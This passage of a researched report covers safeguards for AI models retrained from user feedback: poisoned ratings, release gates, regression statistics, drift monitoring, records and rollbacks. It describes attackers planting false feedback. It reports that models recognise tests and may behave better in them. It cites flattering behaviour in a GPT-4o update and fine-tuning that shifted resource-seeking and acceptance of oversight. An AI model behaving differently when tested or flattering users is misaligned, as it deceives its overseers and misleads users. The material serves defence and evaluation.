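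All the filters failed against subtle abuse labelled as safe, and most made matters worse. Nobody in that setting had labelled similar messages correctly, so the model had nothing to compare the false labels with. A false claim about an obscure subject would pose the same problem, because the attackers may be the only people who rate it.

Weighting users by past accuracy, as Pl@ntNet does, delays an attacker who has to build up a record, but it doesn't stop one with enough accounts. Twelve newcomers acting together can replace the provisional label of a user who has identified 100 species.

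### The influence limiter

In 2007 and 2008, Resnick and Sami developed the influence limiter, a method that guarantees a limit on the damage manipulated ratings can do to a recommender system. These systems use other people's ratings to predict how much someone will like an item.

The operator chooses the number of fake accounts to guard against, n, and the total damage to tolerate, c, measured as added prediction error. Each new account starts with an allowance of c/n. When the account rates an item, the system scales down the rating's effect so that it can't add more error than the allowance. Later, the person who received the recommendation rates the item too, and the account's allowance grows if its rating had moved the prediction closer to the truth and shrinks if it had moved it further away. The harm an account does can therefore exceed the good it has done by at most c/n, so an attacker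 with n accounts can do at most c of net damage.

For example, with c = 1 and n = 100, each account starts with an allowance of 0.01. Suppose a rating needs an allowance of 1 to have its full effect, and each helpful rating doubles the allowance. An honest newcomer reaches 1 after seven helpful ratings. To guard against 100 times as many accounts (10,000), the operator must start everyone at 0.0001, and the same newcomer needs 14 helpful ratings, only twice as many.

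During the wait that this guarantee requires, the system partly ignores what honest newcomers tell it. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c). They also proved that any method with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, lose about that much, because an informed person and a random guesser look alike until they have rated many items. It follows that no useful system can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, since it would have to discard everything that honest people said.

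The guarantee covers net damage, which suits a recommender better than a model that learns facts. An attacker can rate honestly on a hundred subjects, then use the accumulated credit to support one lie. The guarantee still holds, but that lie may be all the attacker wanted. The method also counts only a rating's immediate effect, not how it may distort later predictions, and it works only if the right answer eventually becomes known. That could happen on iNaturalist, when specialists settle a beetle's name. A chatbot's operator seldom learns whether a reply was right, and can't easily measure how one rating changed billions of shared weights.

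Later work has extended such guarantees, but not to chatbots. *PORE*, by Jia, Liu and colleagues, can make an existing recommender provably robust against fake users. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* limits the damage from each malicious user in a community whose members decide whom to deal with.

### Coordinated voting and sudden shifts

Accounts that look harmless individually may be detectable as a group, for instance if they rate the same few subjects in the same direction within an hour. Searching for such groups is more promising than inspecting each example's content. Baumgärtner and colleagues found their poisoned replies so similar to the originals that detection was ineffective, but training the reward model and the language model on separate data weakened the attack.

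Honest people also act together. A class on a field trip may photograph the same beetle and accept the name their teacher gives, and programmers who read about a bug on a forum may all reject the same suggestion that afternoon. Even an accurate detector will mostly flag honest people, because attackers are rare. If it catches all 20 fake accounts but also flags 1% of 100,000 honest ones, 1,000 of the 1,020 flagged accounts are innocent. Leaving their ratings out of one training run would do these users little harm, but banning them would do more. Bursztein adds that attackers sometimes give fake likes to other people's work to get those people punished, so an operator shouldn't assume that whoever benefits from fake votes arranged them.

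Operators can also monitor ratings by subject instead of by account. If a subject that normally gets two ratings a week suddenly gets 100, the system can hold them back until a person has reviewed the claim. This addresses the weakness the MIT study exposed, because it responds to the number of ratings on one subject, however small their share of the total. A patient attacker could avoid it by adding two ratings a week, but would need almost a year to reach 100 and might lose some accounts in that time.

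Holding ratings back delays honest corrections when many people have noticed the same thing, such as a medicine recall or a change in a species' name. It also suits retraining in slow batches better than a five-hour training cycle.

For factual claims, the reviewer should check a source instead of counting the votes again. Most operators can't pay for enough expert time to check every disputed claim, so some false feedback will get through. To remove its effects later, operators need records of which accounts contributed to each update.

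## Testing each update before it goes live

The filters will miss some false feedback and some honest mistakes, so an operator also has to test each updated checkpoint. The problems this release gate can catch depend on its stages, the number of test cases and how often the operator uses it.

### The stages of a release gate

Teams usually run quick, cheap tests first and try the update on real users last, so that they can catch a bad checkpoint before it affects anyone. The times below are rough estimates because they depend on the model and its traffic.

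| Stage | What it can catch | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test sets | Lost skills, such as recognising bees | Minutes to hours |
| Behaviour and safety tests | Flattery, deception, help with dangerous requests | Minutes to hours, once someone has written the tests |
| Hands-on review | Odd tone or judgement that nobody wrote a test for | Days |
| Running unseen beside the old checkpoint | Changed answers to current requests | Hours to days |
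| A small share of live traffic | Crashes, delays, bad reactions from users | Hours for crashes, days or weeks for the rest |
| Full release | Rare faults, and faults that appear only at scale | As long as the model is live |

A fixed test set makes scores comparable across checkpoints, but it can't reveal faults that its questions don't cover. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its coding product, that limited the length of replies. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating users' complaints, engineers ran a broader set of tests, found a 3% drop on one of them and removed the instruction four days after its release. The instruction didn't change the model's weights, but a retrained checkpoint can pass a narrow test set in the same way.

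A failed safety test should block a release however good the average score is. At the time of the GPT-4o update, the tests OpenAI used to block releases mostly covered harm by malicious users, while it used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. Models can often recognise tests, and may behave better in them than in normal use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified nearly all examples from traditional test sets as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations.

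More realistic tests reduce that problem. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the candidate model write a new one. Using about 1.3 million conversations, it estimated how often successive GPT-5 models would show 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour after release. The typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated as 7 or 15. The worst estimates were wrong by a factor of about ten. The method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. On a service with 100 million messages a day, a fault that occurs in 1 in 400,000 messages would appear 250 times a day.

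Hands-on reviewers can notice problems that no test measures, but this only helps if their doubts can stop a release, as the GPT-4o review showed. They also need time to use the model for varied tasks, which nobody can do properly for five checkpoints a day.

In the next stage, often called shadow testing, both checkpoints receive the same live requests, but users see only the old one's answers. If both checkpoints give the beetle in a photograph the same name, they are either both right or both wrong, so experts need to check only the disagreements, as *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) shows. If the checkpoints disagree on 0.5% of requests, their accuracy can't differ by more than 0.5 percentage points, and nobody has to check anything. In replayed tests where some checking was necessary, this approach took a median of 327 expert labels, compared with 2,906 when requests were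 chosen at random.

The saving doesn't apply to chatbots, because two good replies rarely match word for word. Shadow testing also roughly doubles the computing needed while it runs, and it can't show how people would react to the new answers. For an agent that sends emails or edits files, the operator has to simulate the results of the candidate's actions, or the live model and the candidate would both carry out each task.

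An operator can see how users react to a new checkpoint only in live traffic. It might release the checkpoint to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, pausing at each step. Each pause has to be long enough for the relevant faults to appear.

A five-hour cycle like the one Cursor ran therefore leaves time for little more than automated tests. An operator that updates daily could run those tests on every checkpoint and put one checkpoint a week through the slower stages. Users who need stability could stay on the weekly version, and the others would use a model at most seven updates past the last fully tested one.

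### Telling a real change from noise

Two models can score differently even if neither training method is better. iNaturalist measured this in 2024, after noticing that its accuracy figures drifted from month to month. It trained a second copy of version 2.11 with the same list of species but a different selection from the same pool of photographs. Staff then tested both models on the same 1,000 observations from each major group of organisms. The scores differed by less than about 2%, so iNaturalist decided to be suspicious of any new training technique that raised scores by less than that.

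The size of the test probably explains some of the difference. In a group of 1,000 observations, if exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of them, chance alone can easily produce an accuracy gap of up to 2 percentage points. The experiment also compared only two models, and a third might have differed more. Still, the result is a sound reason to be cautious about a one-point gain.

Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, found similar reason for caution in other kinds of model, mostly small ones that make predictions from tables of data. The study examined what happens when developers accept every update that scores higher on their validation data. Among accepted updates that had gained half a point or less, between 38% and 64% were no better, or worse, on new data. For gains above two points, the figure was 0% to 4%.

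Small gains are unreliable partly because developers often choose the best of many candidates and then judge it by the same score they used to choose it. Luck probably raised that score. Sunaryono's method chooses a candidate on two-thirds of the data, judges it on the remaining third, and repeats this with the thirds rotated. It accepts an update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a set minimum. The share of accepted updates that brought no improvement fell to 1.7% or less.

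An operator can calculate in advance how many cases it needs. Suppose the old model succeeds at a rate p₁ and the new one at p₂, and each handles a separate group of n cases. The usual standards are a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. These standards give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula:

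n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For 80% and 81%, this is 7.84 × (0.160 + 0.154) / 0.0001, or about 25,000 cases per group. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number:

| Success rates to tell apart | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|
| 80% and 85% | 900 |
| 80% and 82% | 6,000 |
| 80% and 81% | 25,000 |
| 80% and 80.5% | 99,000 |

If users rate 1% of replies, 25,000 ratings require 2.5 million replies from each model. A small product may never collect that many between daily updates.

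Running both models on the same cases requires fewer cases than testing them separately, because easy and hard cases then affect both equally. If the new model fixes 3% of cases and breaks 2%, a net gain of one point, about 3,900 shared cases are enough to detect the gain. This works for fixed test sets and shadow testing, but not for an ordinary A/B test, in which each user sees only one model.

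Faults that affect few requests are especially hard to find in an average. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error that sent 0.8% of requests for one of the company's models to the wrong servers in August 2025. Benchmarks, spot checks and trials with small groups of users missed this and two other faults in the software that ran its models. If the misrouted requests had failed 20 percentage points more often than usual, the overall success rate would have fallen by only 0.16 points, and detecting that drop from an 80% starting point would have taken nearly a million cases per group. Checking directly for misrouted requests would have taken much less work than running a larger test of quality.

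### Two meanings of "no significant regression"

Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor checked that each Composer checkpoint had "no significant regressions", but they don't give the statistical rule. The phrase could mean a lenient rule, which releases an update unless the data show clear harm, or a strict one, which releases it only if the data rule out harm larger than a set tolerance.

Suppose the tolerance is a loss of 2 points, and a test finds a loss of 1 point with a margin of error of 3. The true change could be anywhere from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 2. The lenient gate releases the update because a loss above 2 points isn't proven, while the strict gate rejects it because such a loss is still possible. With the lenient gate, an operator can make an update more likely to pass by testing it less, since a smaller test has a wider margin of error.

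Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated the lenient and strict gates for a model judged on 32 kinds of task, with 512 test cases for each. The model had become worse at one kind of task by slightly more than the tolerance. The lenient gate released it in 99.7% of trials and the strict gate in 2.6%. Most of those releases would have done little damage, because the loss was only just over the tolerance. But in a separate calculation with a loss four times the tolerance, a lenient gate still released the model 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a strict one.

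The strict rule also blocks good updates when there are too few test cases to prove them safe. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to models that read handwritten digits, it kept the old model in every run, even when the candidate had higher average accuracy. That may be acceptable for a medical program, but a site that suggests beetle names could set a wider tolerance.

### Why frequent updates weaken a gate

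A gate that works well once can fail when an operator uses it every day. Suppose a bad candidate has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If G bad candidates go through separate tests, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^G

This risk is 5% for one candidate, 40% for ten and 79% for 30. At its fastest, Cursor's cycle could produce 30 candidates in just over six days. Most candidates from a healthy loop aren't bad, so the real risk would be lower, but it still grows with every attempt. It also grows within a single update if developers try many versions. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, searching 100 harmful candidates without a correction led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the permitted error among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

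No such correction is needed when a single candidate must pass the tests for all 32 kinds of task. A model that has become worse at one kind must still pass the test for it, and the other 31 tests can't raise its chance of being approved.

Reusing the same test cases also weakens the test, because developers see which changes raise the score and make more like them, so the model gradually comes to fit the test. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, studied this problem for medical software, where good test data are scarce. They limited what developers could learn by telling them only whether each update had passed. Even then, ten rounds of passes and failures could have led to any of 1,023 different tests, and adjusting the statistics for all of them makes approval very hard. Their methods allow a less strict adjustment by accounting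 for the similarity between successive models and carrying unused error allowance over to later tests.

Quality can also decline when a gate applies its rule correctly every time. Suppose the gate accepts any checkpoint that is no more than 0.5 points worse than the previous one. If every update loses exactly 0.5 points, all of them pass, and after 30 updates accuracy has fallen by 15 points, for example from 80% to 65%. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, and it can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved.

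### Fixed baselines and error budgets

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) found in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* that comparing every candidate with a fixed baseline, such as the first released version, isn't enough to prevent gradual decline. They simulated a diagnostic program judged by the share of sick patients it flagged and the share of healthy patients it correctly didn't flag. An update could be approved despite losing up to 5 points on one measure if it improved the other.

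In one simulation, a developer kept proposing updates that lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between them. In another, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The final scores, which were almost the same on both measures, depended on the comparison:

| What each candidate had to match | Steadily worsening proposals | Proposals that rose, then rose and fell |
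|---|---|---|
| Starting score, for reference | 79% | 70% |
| Last approved version only | 72% | 80% |
| Original version only | 78% | 75% |
| Every approved version, with an error budget | 78% | 80% |

Comparing each update only with the last version allowed a slow decline. Comparing it only with the original didn't protect later gains, so a model that had reached 80% could fall back to its starting level and still pass. Comparing it with every approved version avoided both problems. If the tests were right, this rule with a tolerance of 0.5 points would keep the live model within 0.5 points of the best version ever approved.

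To compare a new version with older ones, the operator has to run them all on current cases, because last year's scores came from last year's data. iNaturalist also adds species to its model, so a fair comparison should cover the species that both versions can identify and report the new ones separately. Data drift also weakens the statistical guarantees of methods for approving updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods control errors only if the distribution of the data stays the same.

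An error budget limits the chance of approving a bad update by luck. The operator sets a total acceptable chance and divides it among the tests, so more tests mean a stricter standard for each. In the 2019 simulations, the error rates for any 15 consecutive rounds could add up to no more than 20%. Feng and colleagues concluded that an automatic gate couldn't control errors indefinitely without blocking or delaying many good updates. They suggested that experts review the product thoroughly every couple of years, with the automatic gate used between reviews.

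Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, spread one budget over an unlimited number of updates. In a slightly simplified form, update number r gets this share of the total budget δ:

δᵣ = 6δ / (π² × r²)

The shares shrink quickly enough that they never add up to more than δ. If δ is 5%, the first update may use 3.0%, the second 0.76%, the tenth 0.03% and the thirtieth 0.003%. A stricter standard requires more test cases, but the number grows slowly. For the same power, the thirtieth update needs about three times as many as the first.

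Sun and colleagues tested this on AI agents that analyse data and decide, for example, whether a new drug product is equivalent to an existing one. When a claim was untrue, the agents were supposed to make it at most 5% of the time. When nobody checked the updates, that rate reached 9.8% in one example and 18.3% in another over ten rounds of changes proposed by a language model. With the budget, it stayed at or below 4.5%, and the agents kept 82% and 96% of the ability to detect true effects that they would have had with the best valid updates.

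Those agents were unusually easy to test because a computer could generate as many fresh datasets with known answers as the gate required. An operator of a species model would need new photographs identified by experts, and a hospital would need new patients. For them, the budget is a strong reason to update less often, because each test needs fresh cases and is stricter than the last.

A team with an error budget still needs the fixed baseline. If the rule allows each update to lose 0.5 points against the previous version, 30 updates can lose 15 points in total, even if every test is perfectly accurate.

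### Cases that used to work

A higher average can conceal many new mistakes. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 80% to 81% on 10,000 photographs:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 7,600 | 400 |
| **Old model wrong** | 500 | 1,500 |

The update raised accuracy from 80% to 81% on 10,000 cases by fixing 500 and breaking 400. Researchers call the broken cases negative flips and usually report them as a share of the cases the old model got right, here 400 / 8,000, or 5%. Another update could also reach 81% by fixing 100 cases and breaking none, and a release check based only on average accuracy would give both updates the same score.

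Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips (questions the old model got right and the new one got wrong) in five updates to open language models. Each update raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. The older models had solved between 43 and 125 of 164 programming problems, and each new model failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one new model answered "howler monkey", where the old one had correctly said "blue whale".

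Going back to the old model also breaks cases that the new one got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined how well models judged whether a document answered a search. Llama 3.1 got 6.7% of Llama 3's correct judgements wrong, while going back to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of Llama 3.1's correct judgements.

Newly broken cases do the most harm to people who have learned when to trust the model. Imagine a volunteer who knows that a model is good at ladybirds and poor at ground beetles. They accept its ladybird names without checking, and check and correct every ground beetle. Then an update arrives:

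| | Share of photographs | Old accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladybirds | 60% | 98% | 95% |
| Ground beetles | 40% | 53% | 60% |
| All | 100% | 80% | 81% |

The model's accuracy has risen by one percentage point, but the share of photographs that end up with a wrong name has risen from 1.2% to 3.0%. The new mistakes are all among the ladybirds, where the volunteer no longer checks for them. The better accuracy on ground beetles saves the volunteer some work but doesn't reduce the number of wrong names, because the volunteer was already correcting the model's mistakes there. A beginner who accepted every suggestion would end up with slightly fewer wrong names after the update.

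iNaturalist's model is particularly exposed to this problem. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips are most likely when developers add categories, and iNaturalist adds species in most releases. A beetle that the model used to name correctly may now lose out to a newly added lookalike. Training can protect the old species' lead over their competitors, but the model may then learn the new ones less well.

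Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. The old model got some of these wrong where the new one had been right, so only one of the three examples they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. They also chose the measure of risk after seeing the results, so an operator who has to choose it beforehand might do worse.

A simpler safeguard is to set a separate limit on newly broken cases, with a stricter limit where mistakes do more harm or users rarely check. The operator can keep a collection of important cases that earlier versions handled correctly and test every candidate on it, adding new cases so that developers don't train for the collection. If an update is worth releasing despite some losses, the operator should list in the release notes the kinds of cases the model now handles less reliably, so that the volunteer knows to start checking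 ladybirds again.

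## Watching the live model, keeping records and undoing an update

Some faults get past every check before release, and others appear only after release, when users start asking for different things. The operator then has to notice the problem, find its cause and perhaps undo an update. It can do this only if it began keeping records before anything went wrong.

### The same inputs for every checkpoint

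An operator can measure behaviour drift by running a fixed set of inputs on every checkpoint and comparing the outputs. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring drift as the share of requests for which two consecutive versions choose a different kind of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. A change may be an improvement, so the comparison only shows which requests someone should inspect. Replacing a right answer with a wrong one doesn't count as a change, because both are answers, so the operator has to score correctness separately.

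An unchanged model can appear to drift too, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model. If the two sets differ on 3% of requests, a 4% difference between versions is weak evidence of a change.

Kaplan created drift on purpose by fine-tuning two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score didn't change, although two kinds clearly shifted: seeking resources or influence, and accepting human oversight. One of the models, which could reason step by step before answering, behaved with reasoning on like a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training examples were harmful. The same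 weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose when reasoning was off. An operator that lets users turn reasoning down should therefore run its fixed inputs at each setting.

The tests should also be run on the product people use. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and escalation, through the API (the connection programmers use) as on the ChatGPT website.

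### What changed in GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions. When asked to work out step by step whether a number was prime, GPT-4 was right 84.0% of the time in March and 51.1% in June, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2% on the same task.

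Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, disputed the common view that the study proved GPT-4 had become less capable. The first version of the study tested only numbers that were prime, so a model that always said "yes" would have scored 100%. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March model called almost all of them prime and the June model called almost all of them composite. They concluded that GPT-4 had been poor at testing for primes all along and that its usual guess had changed. The coding test was also flawed, because the June model tended to add text around its code and the first version of the study counted such replies as failures without checking whether the code was correct.

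The drop from 84.0% to 51.1% comes from a revised version with equal numbers of primes and composites, so balancing the questions didn't remove it. But Chen and colleagues chose their composites at random, and many such numbers are even or end in 5, which makes them easy to rule out as primes. Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no factor below 30. The March model may have classified the easy composites correctly and guessed the rest.

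A change of format can still break a program that depends on the old one, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. An operator should therefore store full outputs and score their format and correctness separately, so that it can tell a change in formatting from a loss of ability.

### A change detector, step by step

An operator knows when it replaces a checkpoint, but its customers may not. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a detector for customers. Some providers return the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to the likeliest next tokens. Changing the weights usually shifts these numbers, even when the answer stays the same. The detector works as follows:

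1. Every hour, send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
2. Average each token's log probability over the latest 24 requests, and over the 24 before those.
3. Find the gap between the two averages for each token, ignoring its sign. The average of these gaps is the change score.
4. Raise an alarm if the score is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

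Here is an invented example with three tokens:

| Token | Earlier 24 requests | Latest 24 requests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −1.7 | 1.2 |
| B | −1.5 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| C | −3.0 | −4.3 | 1.3 |

The score is (1.2 + 1.1 + 1.3) / 3 = 1.2. If recent scores averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the second limit is 0.10 + 12 × 0.05 = 0.70. The score exceeds both limits, so the detector raises an alarm. The limits are high because identical requests produce slightly different numbers, depending on what else the server is processing and which chip handles the request.

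Chauvin and colleagues watched 189 model services from ten providers in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two declined to give details and two didn't reply, so the true number of changes is unknown.

Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a 100-question algebra test. But the detector can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, and it doesn't show whether the answers have become worse. It also needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on one large marketplace returned them. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, doesn't provide them, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

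### Finding out which kind of drift it is

Operators can detect data drift from statistics on incoming requests, such as their language, length or origin. Suppose 10% of a nature site's photographs usually come from Taiwan. In a random sample of 10,000, chance alone would rarely move that figure by more than 0.6 percentage points, so 14% in one week's sample is a real change. With enough traffic, even trivial changes will be larger than chance would explain, so an alarm should also require the change to reach a minimum size.

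When accuracy falls after an update, either the new weights or the new data could be responsible. An operator that has kept both checkpoints, and labelled samples from before and after, can test every combination. In this invented example, live accuracy fell from 80% in March to 75% in June:

| | March photographs | June photographs |
|---|---|---|
| **March checkpoint** | 80% | 74% |
| **June checkpoint** | 81% | 75% |

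The June checkpoint is slightly better on both sets, so the photographs have become harder and a rollback would lower accuracy to 74%. If the June checkpoint had scored 75% on the March photographs while the March checkpoint still scored 80% on the June ones, the update would be the cause.

If the same checkpoint starts giving different outputs for the same inputs, beyond its usual variation, the fault is probably in the software or hardware that runs it. If accuracy falls while inputs and outputs both look stable, the right answers may have changed, for example because taxonomists split a species, and detecting that requires fresh labels.

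Ordinary error monitoring won't catch most of these problems, because a fluent wrong answer doesn't trigger a software error. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) suggests tracking the length of outputs, their similarity to earlier ones, and user satisfaction. These measures are easy to track, but satisfaction needs careful interpretation, since users liked the flattering GPT-4o update and their approval counted in favour of releasing it.

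### Looking beyond the average

An update can help most users and harm a few. Suppose 95% of a chatbot's users write in English and 5% in Welsh:

| | Share of requests | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 90% | 92% |
| Welsh | 5% | 85% | 65% |
| All | 100% | 89.8% | 90.7% |

The average has risen by almost a point, while Welsh speakers now get more than twice as many wrong answers. According to the sample-size formula used for release tests, the operator needs about 70 checked Welsh requests from before the update and 70 from after to detect this loss. A random sample of 1,000 requests would include only about 50 in Welsh, so the operator should sample small groups separately. Checking many groups produces more false alarms, just as testing many candidates lets more bad ones through, so the operator should retest any apparent loss on fresh cases.

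Operators often don't know users' age, ethnicity or health, and collecting that information creates privacy risks. They can still compare the model's behavior across languages, regions and types of request, and rerun the tests that vary a user's personal details.

Averages can also hide when in a conversation a behavior occurs. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 directed distressed users to outside help at similar rates on the ChatGPT website. GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, while GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on. GPT-5's pattern would better serve a user whose distress is growing.

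### What a version name guarantees

Providers now offer names that stay with one version, names that move to the newest version, or both. Their promises differ:

- **Anthropic:** Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the weights and configuration behind a model ID won't change. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, these IDs have had no date, but an updated version still gets a new ID. Shorter aliases for some earlier models point to the latest dated version.
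- **Google:** Google stated in July 2026 that its "stable" models "usually don't change". Names that end in "latest" move with each release, after two weeks' notice by email.
- **OpenAI:** OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that snapshots lock in a version, but the only name it lists is the undated "gpt-6-astra". A separate name, "chat-latest", follows the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced it in May 2026 and moved it to a newer model in June, August and October.

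A model can change substantially while its name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues tested "gpt-5-chat-latest" in October 2025 and compared the results with a benchmark run from that August. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. Differences between the two test runs might explain part of the change, but GPT-4o scored about the same both times.

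A model's behaviour can change even when its name doesn't. Anthropic warns that updates to its safety classifiers, request routing and sampling software can cause minor differences in behaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images. It kept the same model names and advised customers who used images to run their evaluations again.

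Release notes can explain such changes, though sometimes late. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* disclose that a change on 10 January 2026 accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 spent thinking at its "Extended" setting. OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February, 25 days later. After the GPT-4o failure, the company promised to explain the known limitations of even small updates. Its note on a May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant describes the replies as easier to read and better paced, and announces the removal of one feature. However, the note gives no test results and doesn't identify any requests the model now handles less well.

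### What to store for each prediction

Suppose a hospital wants to know why a diagnostic program rated a patient as low-risk in June. The operator would need:

- **The checkpoint:** a unique identifier for the weights that were running, and a saved copy of them. A product name isn't enough.
- **The full input:** the patient's data as the model received it, along with any system prompt, stored memories and retrieved documents.
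- **The settings:** the reasoning level, the degree of randomness, the alarm threshold, the available tools and the version of the software that ran the model.
- **The output and what followed:** the prediction, what the program displayed and whether staff acted on it.
- **The training history:** the parent checkpoint, every feedback batch added since, the filters and aggregation rule applied to each batch, the weights of the reward signals, the test results and the name of whoever approved the release.

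The saved output matters because running the model again may not reproduce it exactly, even with the same weights and input. Repeated runs can show whether the prediction was typical. If 19 of 20 runs also predict a low risk, the operator should look for a cause in the weights or the input. If only two do, chance played a large part in the original prediction.

The training history shows which feedback could have affected a prediction, but not which feedback did. To test whether one batch affected it, the operator can train a second model without that batch and compare the two models' predictions.

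These records take up space and can contain sensitive information. An 8-billion-weight model stored at two bytes per weight takes 16 gigabytes, so saving a new checkpoint every five hours would add about 28 terabytes a year. A model with a trillion weights would need 125 times as much. An operator could keep every checkpoint for a few months, then keep only those that made high-stakes predictions. The operator should also limit who can read the stored inputs and how long they are kept.

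Customers of a commercial provider can save inputs, outputs, dates and version names, but usually not the model's weights. They may also lose access to old versions. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that in June 2026 the company gave developers six months' notice that it would remove several older image models.

### Reward reports

A reward report is a public document about a system that keeps learning. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* because existing documents, such as model cards, mostly describe a model at one moment. A card may give a chatbot's test scores but not explain why its operator began training on thumbs-up clicks.

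The report has six sections, covering the system's basic details, what it optimises, whom it affects, how it works, how the operator tests it and how the operator will maintain it. The operator states how often the system retrains and why, which data they discard, and which measures they watch but leave out of the reward, such as differences between demographic groups. They also name events that would trigger a new review.

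Gilbert and colleagues regard the changelog as the main difference between their reports and other documents. Each entry records an update, the reason for it and what the operator has learned since the previous report. For the April 2025 GPT-4o update, an entry could have recorded that there was a new reward signal based on user ratings and no test for sycophancy. Reviewers could then have questioned the missing test, though the entry wouldn't have prevented the failure.

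The researchers wrote an example report for Meta's BlenderBot 3 after corresponding with its designers. They also wrote reports for a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), they hoped that regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission would use the reports, and that the reports would eventually become part of a certification process.

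Reward reports don't seem to have caught on. The Reward Reports website offers a template and invites contributions but lists no company that has adopted the reports. Lambert, in *Deep RL Course*, argues that the burden of documentation falls on the public because companies face little regulation. Outsiders can describe a chatbot's behaviour, but they need the company to disclose how it weights each reward signal and what rules it uses to discard feedback.

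The questions are still useful inside a company. An operator that updates every few hours couldn't write a full report each time, but software could record routine updates. A person would need to write an entry only when the reward signal, the sources of feedback or the filters changed.

### Undoing an update

The quickest remedy is to restore an earlier checkpoint. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini meant to improve the length of replies, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. A rollback requires a saved checkpoint and the system prompt and settings used with it. Because restoring a checkpoint also removes every improvement made after it, an operator may be tempted to choose a later one that still has part of the fault.

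The next option is to retrain without the bad batch. Suppose an operator updates its model weekly and discovers in week 44 that false feedback entered in week 40. It can restore the checkpoint from week 39 and repeat the later training without the false feedback. The operator then has to redo only five weeks of training instead of the complete run.

The feedback from weeks 41 to 44 needs checking too, because users were reacting to a faulty model. Some may have accepted its wrong suggestions, which then became labels. The feedback is also off-policy for the restored checkpoint. It may be safer to discard the affected feedback and collect more.

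The hardest fix to do reliably is machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular contributions from a trained model. A common method trains the model a little further to make the unwanted outputs less likely, mixing in ordinary examples to protect its other skills. This takes less computation than retraining a large model from scratch, but it doesn't reverse all the effects of the bad examples, which also influenced later updates.

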